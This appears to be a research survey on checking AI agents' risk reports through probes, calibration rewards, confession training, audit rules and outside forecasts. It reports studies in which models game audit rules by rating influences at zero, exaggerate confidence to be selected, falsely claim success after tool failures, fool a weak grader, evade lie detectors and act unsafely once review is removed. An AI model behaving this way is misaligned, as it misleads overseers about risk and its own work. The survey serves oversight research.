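Probes can also pick up the wrong property. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes, partly on questions where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. For example, the instruction might be to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers "(13)" and "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, nearly all the probes rated the wrong answers as more truthful. Such a probe could rate an agent's reports as truthful even if the agent slants them because its instructions tell it to win approval.

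Von Klinski and colleagues largely fixed the problem by adding training examples in which the instructions required a false answer. Their new probe separated the answers perfectly on the formatting test and had an AUROC of 97.6% on true and false answers given under the same role-play prompt. The researchers still expect other misleading cues to remain.

### No ground truth for a credence

Researchers can measure a lie detector's accuracy only if they know what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence of belief: a fact stated in the conversation, a consistent answer when the model is under no pressure, or training in which the model could succeed only by absorbing the belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. So the test cases are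 all lies that somebody could detect in at least one setting.

A credence is harder to verify than a belief about a fact. The closest study is *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire. It used probes to recover well-calibrated confidence from a forecasting model's activations, while the model's stated probabilities were overconfident. The study also found that the model had largely settled on its forecast before it began writing its reasoning.

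This suggests that an auditor could measure a gap between stated and internal probabilities. But the gap appeared in ordinary forecasting, so it isn't by itself evidence of shading. An overseer would have to check whether the gap grows when a low estimate wins approval.

Rare harms make the probe hard to calibrate, because even 10,000 cases with a risk of 1 in 1,000 would include only about 10 harms. An auditor could train the probe on problems with known odds, such as lotteries, but would have to assume that the model represents the risks it judges the same way as the risks it calculates.

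### One credence or several

The probabilities inside a model are not credences. *Are language models rational?* (2024) explains that they are about which token comes next, whereas a credence is about whether a whole proposition is true.

Some evidence suggests that different measures of a model's confidence reflect a common internal signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared the confidence that Gemma 3 27B stated with a separate, calibrated measure of its confidence. The two were partly independent, but the activations just before the answer contained nearly all the information in both. Behavioural tests also support a common signal. Smolin and Wilder found that, in the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from many answers.

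The model's belief can shift as it reasons, so an auditor should read the activations at the point where the model makes its report. Smolin and Wilder found that, in two weaker models, about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case depended on which line of reasoning the model followed.

Beliefs may also depend on the role a model is playing. The Bird Labs model favoured the company only when talking to business customers. When it denied this goal to free users, the probe detected only 2% of the denials, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may "believe" the denial in this role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites the argument that a prompt can change a model's beliefs, so a contradiction between two contexts isn't necessarily a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define lies relative to what the model believes in its default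 assistant role. For a risk threshold, it makes more sense to use what the agent believes in the setting where it decides whether to act.

Even a clear internal signal may have no effect on the agent's decision. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a pattern in a model's activations that tracked whether a gambler's gains and losses were final or only on paper. When the researchers compared matched prompts, the strength of this pattern did not predict the model's own bets. An overseer could check for this problem in an audit by altering the agent's internal risk estimate and seeing whether its decision changes.

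### Training can spoil a probe

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes how using a probe's score as a training signal may make a model more honest or may teach it to lie in ways the probe misses. The paper's detector responded mainly to whether an answer was true, but the researchers could fool it with an answer they constructed by hand.

A developer can keep the audit probe out of training, but ordinary training may still make it less accurate. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes' average AUROC on unfamiliar topics fell to 0.376, worse than guessing, after reinforcement learning that did not use the probes. The paper argues that the information about truth survives and that better probe training can recover it. In its own experiments, probes trained only on contexts where the model was compliant scored near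 zero, which means they reversed true and false. Probes trained on both compliant and deceptive contexts scored a perfect 1.0 at the model's final layer.

An overseer would need to retrain and retest its probe whenever the developer updates the model. Outside assessors can do this only if the developer gives them continued access to the model's internals.

### Whether models can report their own states

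An agent can report its credence accurately only if it has access to that credence. If it doesn't, a gap between its internal and stated credences could be an honest error. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on this access as mixed.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that models make up some of their self-descriptions, and counts a self-report as introspective only if the model registers its internal state before describing it. To test for introspection, researchers can alter a model's activations and ask it what has changed. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) did this while keeping the visible text the same, and found that the changes affected the model's reports.

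Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more sceptical. They found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulation of their input, so the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. In another kind of test, models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input did just as well, so success on this test does not require introspection.

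An internal state can also affect a model's actions without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) added a pattern associated with pain to a model's activations and offered it buttons described as relieving pain at the user's expense. Without the pattern, the model never pressed a harmful button. When it did press one, it mentioned pain 5.8% of the time with the pattern present and 15.2% of the time when it had only the transcript. An agent's credence could similarly influence its decision but be missing from its report, even if the agent didn't intend to deceive.

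Irrelevant features of a prompt can have a similar effect. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three small models and found that attitude cues raised their stated confidence and weakened its connection to their internal probabilities.

Models also sometimes confess to faults they do not have. Cooney and colleagues asked an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours, and it falsely admitted to them in 17.5 to 20% of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Training models to disclose their faults may make their confessions more accurate, but an overseer should measure how often a model confesses falsely before treating an admission of shading as proof.

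## Experiments that reward or audit models' own reports

A developer that can't reliably read an agent's credence from its activations can try to train the agent to state it, or reward it for honest reports and check a sample of them. Most such experiments measured ordinary error, because the models gained nothing by giving a false figure. The two main exceptions are a pair of audit experiments from October 2026, which rewarded models more for some false reports than for honest ones, and some of the work on confessions, which used models that researchers had trained to lie.

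### Training on a proper score

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward does not penalize guessing, so models learn to guess confidently.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also had the model state its confidence, q, and subtracted a Brier score from the reward:

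reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A model with a chance p of being right does best by stating q = p, and its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also has a reason to give the answer most likely to be right.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small Qwen model on 20,000 questions that each draw on two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often be unsure. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

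| Training | Calibration error on familiar questions | Calibration error on six unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward barely affected accuracy on the familiar questions (62.1%, compared with 63.0% under the ordinary reward). Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks, where confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 percentage points on average (an error of 0.21). Damani and colleagues describe the remaining error there as often high in absolute terms.

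This measure of calibration barely detects errors in estimates of small risks. If a model stated a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each of a thousand actions whose true risk was 1 in 1,000, its calibration error would be 0.0009, lower than any in the table. The training signal is also weak, since a Brier reward penalizes this understatement by less than a millionth of a point.

The weight on the Brier score matters too. If a developer doubles it, an honest model with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. The model then does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence close to zero, which earns about 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models learn to do this. With the doubled weight, a small Qwen model's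 accuracy on a similar set of questions fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. On one set of maths problems it fell to almost zero. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Tan and colleagues proved which rewards avoid this. The main requirement is that an honest model's expected reward never falls as its chance of being right rises. A developer that trains an agent to report risk would need a similar safeguard. Otherwise the agent could get a perfect accuracy score by picking an action certain to cause harm and reporting a risk of 100%.

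One of the rewards that meets the requirement is also much more sensitive to small risks than the Brier score is. It pays q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated probability of being correct, so wrong answers given with near certainty are penalized heavily. If q is instead the stated probability that an action is harmless, and the true risk of harm is 1 in 1,000, reporting 1 in 10,000 lowers the expected reward by 0.0014 points. The loss is the same under the log score and about 1,700 times smaller under the Brier score. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with this reward were among the least overconfident. But on one set of maths problems, accuracy on the easy questions was 33%, compared with 53% under the ordinary reward.

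A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the Brier-based reward and also uses the confidence that the model expresses while reasoning.

All of these experiments measured ordinary error. The models earned reward for accuracy and calibration, and none gained anything by sounding safe. Training that also rewarded models for winning approval could teach them to understate risks.

### Training models to confess

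In December 2025, Joglekar and co-authors at OpenAI described a way to reward honesty separately from task performance. After answering, the model receives another message requesting a confession, a report on how well it followed its instructions. An AI judge rewards the confession only for accuracy, so the model should gain nothing by hiding a fault in it.

The researchers applied the method to GPT-5-Thinking and tested the model on tasks that differed from the training tasks and that sometimes lead models to cheat or make things up. The model already confessed to most faults before the training and did slightly better afterwards. The researchers attributed the missed confessions to confusion or ambiguity and found no deliberate omissions before or after the training. False confessions became slightly more common on some tests.

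There was little dishonesty for the training to remove, so these tests mostly measured ordinary error. Another experiment comes closer to a real temptation to deceive. A model learned to fool a weak grader into believing that it had written the required number of words in each line. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of the wrong answers, but the share that the model confessed to rose to almost 100%. However, the model had no reason to lie in its confession, whereas an agent that shades its risk estimates would lose its approval by confessing.

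Li (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, started with a model that lies when questioned and trained it on data that included false answers to simple questions, each followed by an honest admission. Li then gave the trained model a hidden objective and questioned it. Questioning detected hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, compared with 0 for a model without this training, which lied under the same questioning. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, while the other model revealed none.

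Without the lies in the training data, the training had almost no effect, because the model was already honest about the simple questions. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on a different set of self-reports and raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar tests, three of which used models trained to lie. They also tried to create a special section of the output in which the model would always be honest, but this worked no better than training it to be honest in its ordinary answers, and the model told the same lies in the special section.

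To train an agent to confess to shading, a developer would therefore need examples of reports that the agent would otherwise have shaded, and a judge that could identify them. OpenAI's judge could often check a confession against the model's work, but a judge given only a risk estimate, such as 1 in 10,000, would have nothing to check the confession against. The developer could create examples by telling the agent the true risk, as in training a probe, but here too the training might not carry over to risks that the agent estimates for itself.

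False confessions are also a problem for auditors. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested ways of getting models to describe their own hidden behaviours in eight settings. With the paper's own method, models claimed distinctive behaviours they did not have far less often than with the alternatives, but such claims still made up most of its wrong answers. A false report can do more damage than silence, because the auditor may investigate the wrong problem or punish an honest agent.

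### When a higher figure attracts more checks

An overseer with limited time might check the most worrying reports first. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can make honesty a losing strategy even under a proper scoring rule.

In one setup, a model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. For example, a model that predicts which of two candidates will get a job might rate the influence of their qualifications and of their race. An auditor can test a rating by changing that part of the input a few times and counting how often the answer changes. The model's reward falls by the squared difference between its rating and the fraction of trials in which the answer changed.

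Suppose that changing one part of the input actually changes the answer half the time. With three trials, the measured share of changed answers can never be exactly one half, so an honest rating of 0.5 always loses something when the auditor checks it, 0.083 on average. A rating of 0 would lose 0.333 on average if checked. But if the chance of a check is proportional to the rating, the auditor never checks a rating of 0, so a model can avoid every check and every loss by rating everything at 0.

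Rewarding the model for each rating that the auditor checks creates the opposite problem, because the model then gains by claiming influence for parts that had none. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing what to check without regard to the ratings, which makes honest ratings the model's best strategy. An auditor that still wants to concentrate on high ratings can reserve a fixed share of its checks, which they call a floor, for parts chosen independently of the ratings.

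The floor has to be large enough to outweigh the noise. If every part of the input is like the one in the example, a model that rates them all at 0 loses 0.333 on each check from the floor and nothing on the others, while an honest model loses 0.083 on every check. Honesty is therefore the better strategy only if more than a quarter of the checks come from the floor. A smaller floor is enough when changing the input nearly always changes the answer, because there is then little noise.

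Rare harms require a much larger floor. Suppose an overseer uses the same scheme for risk reports, with three simulated runs per check, and every action carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. An honest agent loses 0.00033 per check to noise, and reporting zero adds only 0.000001 to that loss. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the floor would have to make up 99.7% of the checks. Even with 3,550 runs per check, it would have to make up 22%. When harms are rare, an overseer would do better to ignore the reported figures when choosing what to check.

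Zhang and colleagues first tested the theory on a simple program that always picks the ratings that earn the most reward, using data from 4,000 model answers. When the chance of checking a part was proportional to its rating, the program falsely rated 37% of the parts at 0. Setting a minimum 10% chance of a check made about 98% of the ratings honest, and all of them were honest when checks ignored the ratings. The log score and another proper score gave similar results.

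A further experiment tested five language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each prompt included an instruction to maximise expected reward and a menu of possible ratings, including honest ones and all zeros. When the menu also listed the expected reward for each option, the models nearly always chose zeros under proportional checks and honest ratings under checks that did not depend on the ratings. When the models had to work out the rewards from a description of the rule, the incentives affected their choices much less.

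This experiment gave models a reason to understate risk, but it also told them to follow the reward. It therefore shows that they can exploit a bad audit rule, but not that they would do so unprompted. Models responded less strongly when the rewards weren't listed, which is only mildly reassuring because a more capable model could calculate them itself.

Models can also leave out an important influence without any such incentive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read that Helen had failed a maths test and John had done well, and answered that John was good at maths. It gave gender an influence of 0, although changing the candidates' gender changed its answer. This doesn't show that the model left gender out deliberately, but an auditor using proportional checks would never have tested a rating of 0.

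A regulator can make the same mistake with developers. If a high risk rating brings closer review and a low one brings lighter duties, a developer that understates its risk is also less likely to be caught. The regulator can remove that advantage by investigating a random sample of the low ratings.

### Paying groups of models for honest confidence

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents each propose a result for a web search and state their confidence that it is relevant. A coordinator selects the two most confident agents. Because agents benefit from being selected, they have an incentive to overstate the chance of success, and therefore to understate the chance of failure.

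The agents first stated their confidence with nothing at stake, then under different payment rules. When they were paid only for being selected, they raised their stated confidence by an average of 22 percentage points, and 96% of the agents that could gain a place by exaggerating did so. Adding a Brier score cut the average increase to 7 points, but 52% still exaggerated enough to gain a place. Scoring-rule theory predicts this weakness for agents just short of a cutoff.

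Zhou and colleagues propose a payment called audited pivot scoring, which adds three things to the Brier score:

- It deducts the value of being selected, as Boutilier proposed.
- It charges each agent for the value that the others lose when it takes a place from them. This is the "pivot" charge.
- It pays a selected agent if its result turns out to be relevant.

The coordinator can check only some of the results. It sets the chance of a check before it sees the reports, and divides any payment that depends on the outcome by that chance. If it checks 1 result in 10, each payment after a check is ten times as large. The average payment is the same as with checking every result, so an agent that cares only about its average payment still does best by being honest.

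The researchers tested this with a tool that showed each agent its expected earnings from each possible report. The agent still chose its own report.

| Payment rule | Average change from original confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Searches with the same selection as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection value plus Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Brier score with selection value deducted | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
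| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Under the uncorrected Brier score, 75% of agents crossed the cutoff with the tool, compared with 52% without it. As in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, models exploited a bad rule more when they could see the reward for each report. Weaker models may sometimes report honestly only because they fail to work out their incentives.

Boutilier's deduction accounted for nearly all of the effect. The pivot charge and the payment for relevant results are mainly useful when agents make mistakes in working out their best report, because they roughly double the loss from an exaggeration that changes the selection. They also help somewhat when the coordinator misjudges the value of selection. With an error of 5%, audited pivot scoring produced the same selection as honest reports in 46.5% of cases, compared with about 15% for the deduction alone.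 Neither rate is high enough for a safety rule, and an overseer may find it hard to estimate an AI agent's stake to within 5%.

Checking fewer results also makes the payments much more erratic. When the coordinator checked 1 result in 10 instead of all of them, the variance of the payments was 15 times as high in the web search task and 30 times as high in a second task about database faults. More than half of the rounds had no checks.

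Rare harms would make this far worse. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm and the overseer checks 1 in 10 actions, it will find one harm per 10,000 actions on average, and the agent's penalty for understating the risk will depend almost entirely on that one case. The scheme also requires the coordinator to check some results it did not select. That is easy for search results, but an overseer can't observe the outcome of a dangerous action it blocked, except in simulation.

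### Agents' accounts of their own actions

The studies so far are mostly about numerical reports. An agent can also describe in words what it did or what could go wrong, and researchers can compare that description with its behavior.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. For example, if a test program crashed, the model had no basis for claiming that the tests had passed. The models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of their responses. An instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%. Requiring the models to fill in separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action reduced it to 0.8%.

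In some tasks, the user pressed for a definite answer or asked the model to conceal the failure, which gave the model a reason to misreport. Nearly all the false claims from the first three models tested came from these two kinds of task. When the user demanded a choice between fixed options, the models falsely claimed success 85% of the time under the ordinary prompt.

An overseer could similarly require an agent to list the evidence behind its risk figure. A reader can check that evidence against the agent's logs, which isn't possible for a bare credence. But the form worked here because the logs already showed the failure. It would be less useful for exposing an agent that listed its evidence accurately but understated the risk it implied. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test tasks in which the tools worked, so the form might make models report failures that hadn't occurred.

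An AI agent may recognise a risk and still go ahead. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) took records of AI agents at work, cut each one off just before a risky decision and asked a model to continue. A panel of three AI judges then gave separate ratings for whether the model's reasoning recognised the risk and whether its next action was safe. In one example, a user asks an agent to schedule a computer to shut down at midnight, and the agent finds that the computer is running an intensive care monitor.

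Across 1,249 such cases, leading models acted unsafely in 5 to 7% of those where they could carry out the request safely. When they could not, the rate rose to between 27% and 40%. Most other open-weight models acted unsafely in 58 to 83% of these cases. Models that recognised the risk generally acted more safely, but about half of Llama 3.1 8B's actions were still unsafe when it explicitly described the harm that might follow.

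For a belief-relative threshold, the two kinds of failure need different responses. An agent that doesn't notice the risk makes an honest error that a promise to be truthful would not prevent. An agent that describes the risk and proceeds anyway has reported honestly, so an overseer that reads its reasoning can still block the action. Shang and colleagues found that honest errors were the most common route to an unsafe action. Their judgements about what a model had recognised are less reliable than those about its actions, since even human raters agreed with each other only 64% of the time.

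When the researchers changed a scenario so that nobody could review the action beforehand, 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe. In one case, models that had been careful about sending out customers' personal data sent it once the user had approved this in advance and become unavailable. These tests did not reward models for understating risks.

A real incident shows a similar gap between judgement and conduct. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario and published the results in October. The model attacked just as often when the prompt said the target was a real person with no part in the test. Yet when the researchers asked it about such an attack in a separate conversation, it often said the attack would be harmful. An overseer that asked the model only for its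 opinion would have judged the harm fairly accurately but predicted the model's behaviour poorly.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker sign of the same separation in a game where pairs of agents chose how much risk to take together. After each round, the agents divided the credit or blame. This division was almost unrelated to how much they took their partner's interests into account, and the researchers caution against relying on such self-reports for oversight. They tested only Llama 3.3 70B, and the agents had no reason to give false answers.

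An agent's own judgement of risk can still be useful if its instructions tie that judgement to an action. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents to quit a task if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Across 12 models and 144 simulated tasks, this instruction raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17.

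Results varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and more than doubled its safety score, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit. The instruction is a simple rule that the agent applies to itself based on its own beliefs, and it worked in a setting where the agent lost nothing by stopping. An agent with a stake in getting approval could satisfy the same rule by stating that it had ruled out any harm.

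## Comparison with outside estimates

An overseer can also compare a reporter's figure with an outside estimate, which is a probability for the same event from someone who gains nothing from the approval. Suppose a developer reports a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will cause a disaster, and a panel of outsiders puts the chance at 1 in 1,000. The developer may have deliberately understated the risk, but it may also have seen test results that the panel has not, or it may sincerely read the same evidence more optimistically. The gap is evidence of deliberate understatement only to the extent that the overseer can rule out these other explanations.

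The outsiders also need a reason to be careful and honest. A proper scoring rule gives them little incentive when harms are rare. Economists have therefore designed payments that depend on other people's answers instead of the outcome.

### Paying for honesty without an outcome

One such method is peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed for settings such as product reviews (*Eliciting Informative Feedback*, 2004). Each rater reports what they observed, and the system converts the report into a forecast of what another rater will report. Suppose raters examine an AI agent's plan and say whether it looks dangerous. Suppose also that half of all plans are bad, and that 60% of raters see danger in a bad plan, compared with 20% in a good one. By Bayes' rule, a rater who sees danger should put the chance that the plan is bad at 75%, and the chance that the next rater also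 sees danger at 50%. A rater who sees no danger should put the chance that the next rater sees danger at 33%.

The system scores the forecast implied by each rater's report against the next rater's report. A rater who saw danger but denies it gets the 33% forecast instead of the 50% one, which raises their expected Brier penalty by 0.028. Miller and colleagues proved that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by lying if the others are honest. But the operator must know the percentages in advance, and nobody knows them for a new kind of AI risk.

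The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require this knowledge. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Its score is

ln(share who gave the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

Respondents also earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

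Suppose an overseer asks 100 experts whether the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 10,000. Beforehand, they all think it equally likely that 60 or 20 of them will conclude "yes". As in the previous example, an expert who concludes "yes" expects 50% of the experts to say "yes", and one who concludes "no" expects 33% to. If 60 experts say "yes", the geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 42.5%, so that answer earns a score of ln(0.60/0.425) = 0.34. The other scores are calculated the same way.

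| Experts who say "yes" | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20 of 100 | −0.59 | 0.24 |

An expert who believes "yes" gives the first row a 75% chance. She expects to earn 0.11 points by saying "yes" and to lose 0.19 by saying "no", so lying lowers her expected score by 0.30 points. If a "no" is worth V to her, she stays honest as long as one point is worth more than about 3.3 V. In the running example, the log score required each point to be worth 710 V. The truth serum requires much less here because it depends on other people's answers, which vary a lot, rather than on a harm that almost never occurs.

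*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler method, which divides skilled forecasters into two groups and pays each forecaster for predicting the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and answer well can best predict its median by giving their own best estimate of the truth.

A version of reciprocal scoring was tested on 1,284 people, who forecast quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices a few weeks ahead. One group competed for bonuses based on accuracy. The reciprocal scoring group competed for bonuses based on closeness to the forecasts of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. On the main measure, the two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a group whose bonuses were random. On a second measure, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse. A review, *Mechanisms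 for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), points out that predicting the forecasts of a more skilled panel gave participants a stronger reason to be truthful than predicting those of people like themselves would have.

### Collusion, private knowledge and shared errors

All these payments reward agreement of some kind, so respondents can also do well by agreeing on a wrong answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who win a prize if they all name the same number of future pandemic deaths. They could win by all doing serious modelling and saying 500 million, or by all doing no work and saying zero. If two of them say zero, the third gains nothing by giving a better answer. Karger and colleagues suggest including at least one person whom everyone knows to be careful, which makes zero a bad guess for the others.

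Deliberate collusion is harder to prevent. If the overseer gives equal weight to the two parts of the truth serum, the payments add up to zero. If every developer on a panel agreed to answer "no", they would lose nothing in total, and each would still benefit from a low estimate. For reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues recommend keeping group membership anonymous and comparing each forecaster with several other groups.

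Private knowledge is a more serious problem for risk reports. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who has read an obscure article gains nothing by using it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But outsiders can't find a developer's confidential test result, so reciprocal scoring would reward the developer for leaving it out. The truth serum has a similar weakness, because a developer that alone has seen an alarming result has no reason to expect "yes" to be surprisingly common. These methods can therefore produce a reasonable outside estimate, but they are poor at extracting what only the reporter knows.

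An overseer might get outside estimates from AI models, which are cheap to run and can answer thousands of questions, but their errors tend to coincide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known answers and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome counts as an error for every forecaster. The paper also suggests shared training data and similar training methods as causes.

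*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives clearer evidence because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Two models with no publicly known connection chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so a panel of better models may not be more independent. If several models learned from the same data to underrate a danger, their agreement would make an understated report look correct. An overseer should include people on such a panel and measure how often its members make the same mistakes before relying on it.

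### An insurance fee based on a survey

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes using the truth serum to set fees for government insurance against AI disasters too large for private insurers. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run, based on its risk. A government agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves, would provide the probabilities. For example, experts might estimate how likely an AI system trained with a certain amount of computing power is to cause a certain disaster within a certain time.

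Trout acknowledges that developers would have a reason to understate the risk and would expect others to do the same. One remedy is to increase the truth serum payments until they outweigh the fee. Another is to leave a developer's own answers out when calculating its fee. Under that rule, developers could still coordinate to lower their fees, but each would do better by giving answers that raise its competitors' fees. Trout also proposes having mostly independent experts as respondents, fining collusion heavily, rewarding whistleblowers, and banning participants from polling the experts just before the survey.

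Excluding a developer's own answers removes its reason to understate the risk, but could give it a reason to overstate the risk of models like its rivals'. Including them in a large survey gives each answer little weight, so a developer gains little by understating the risk, but what it knows also has little effect on the estimate. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the fee equals the expected damage, and the agency averages 100 answers. If everyone believes and reports that the risk is 1 in 1,000, the fee is $1 billion. A developer that says 1 in 10,000 instead saves only $9 million. But if it has found evidence that the risk is 1 in 100 and says so, the average rises only to about 1 in 920.

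Trout argues that the survey would still be cheaper than inspections and would let developers share what their private information implies about risk without revealing the information itself. Trout also says the truth serum needs more testing. Even if it works, the fee would be based on the experts' combined view rather than on what the developer believes, so the scheme can charge for risk without establishing whether any particular developer was honest.

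### How far informed outsiders disagree

Estimates of AI risk vary widely even when nobody has a reason to distort them. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and then revised them. For events after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and for AI extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

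| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Discussion did little to close these gaps. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

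The choice of forecasters can also change the benchmark about tenfold. The AI experts who best predicted other people's forecasts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports a similar pattern for extinction from any cause, with the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting others giving 0.4% and the worst fifth giving 7%. Skill at predicting others might be a sign of good judgement, but Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts with each other, and the best group of AI experts had only five members. A regulator should therefore choose its panel and its weights before it sees a developer's figure. Otherwise, the developer could argue for whichever panel comes closest to its own number.

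The wording of the question can matter even more when probabilities are tiny. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement cited a public survey in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected by the format, but nobody in the discussion knew by how much. An overseer should at least ask the reporter and the panel for estimates in the same format.

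Outside estimates can also be out of date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants didn't expect that before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025. A developer with early access to such a result could honestly have reported five times the panel's 0.3% estimate, while a report that understated the risk would look normal next to the outdated figure.

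In early 2026, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reported a similar survey of 77 forecasters. The median estimate was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, at least 200 times as much.

Some disagreement comes from different assumptions about the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progressed rapidly. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. So two honest people who disagreed only about the speed of progress could give estimates of the risk by 2030 that differ about twelvefold.

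Nobody yet knows which of these groups is most accurate. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute says it hopes to learn more when the tournament's questions about 2030 resolve. Even those results may provide little evidence about catastrophes later in the century.

### What a gap can still reveal

If a developer believed the risk was 0.3% but reported 0.03%, its reported estimate would still be well above those of the lowest quarter of forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues. Nobody could tell from the number alone that the developer had understated the risk.

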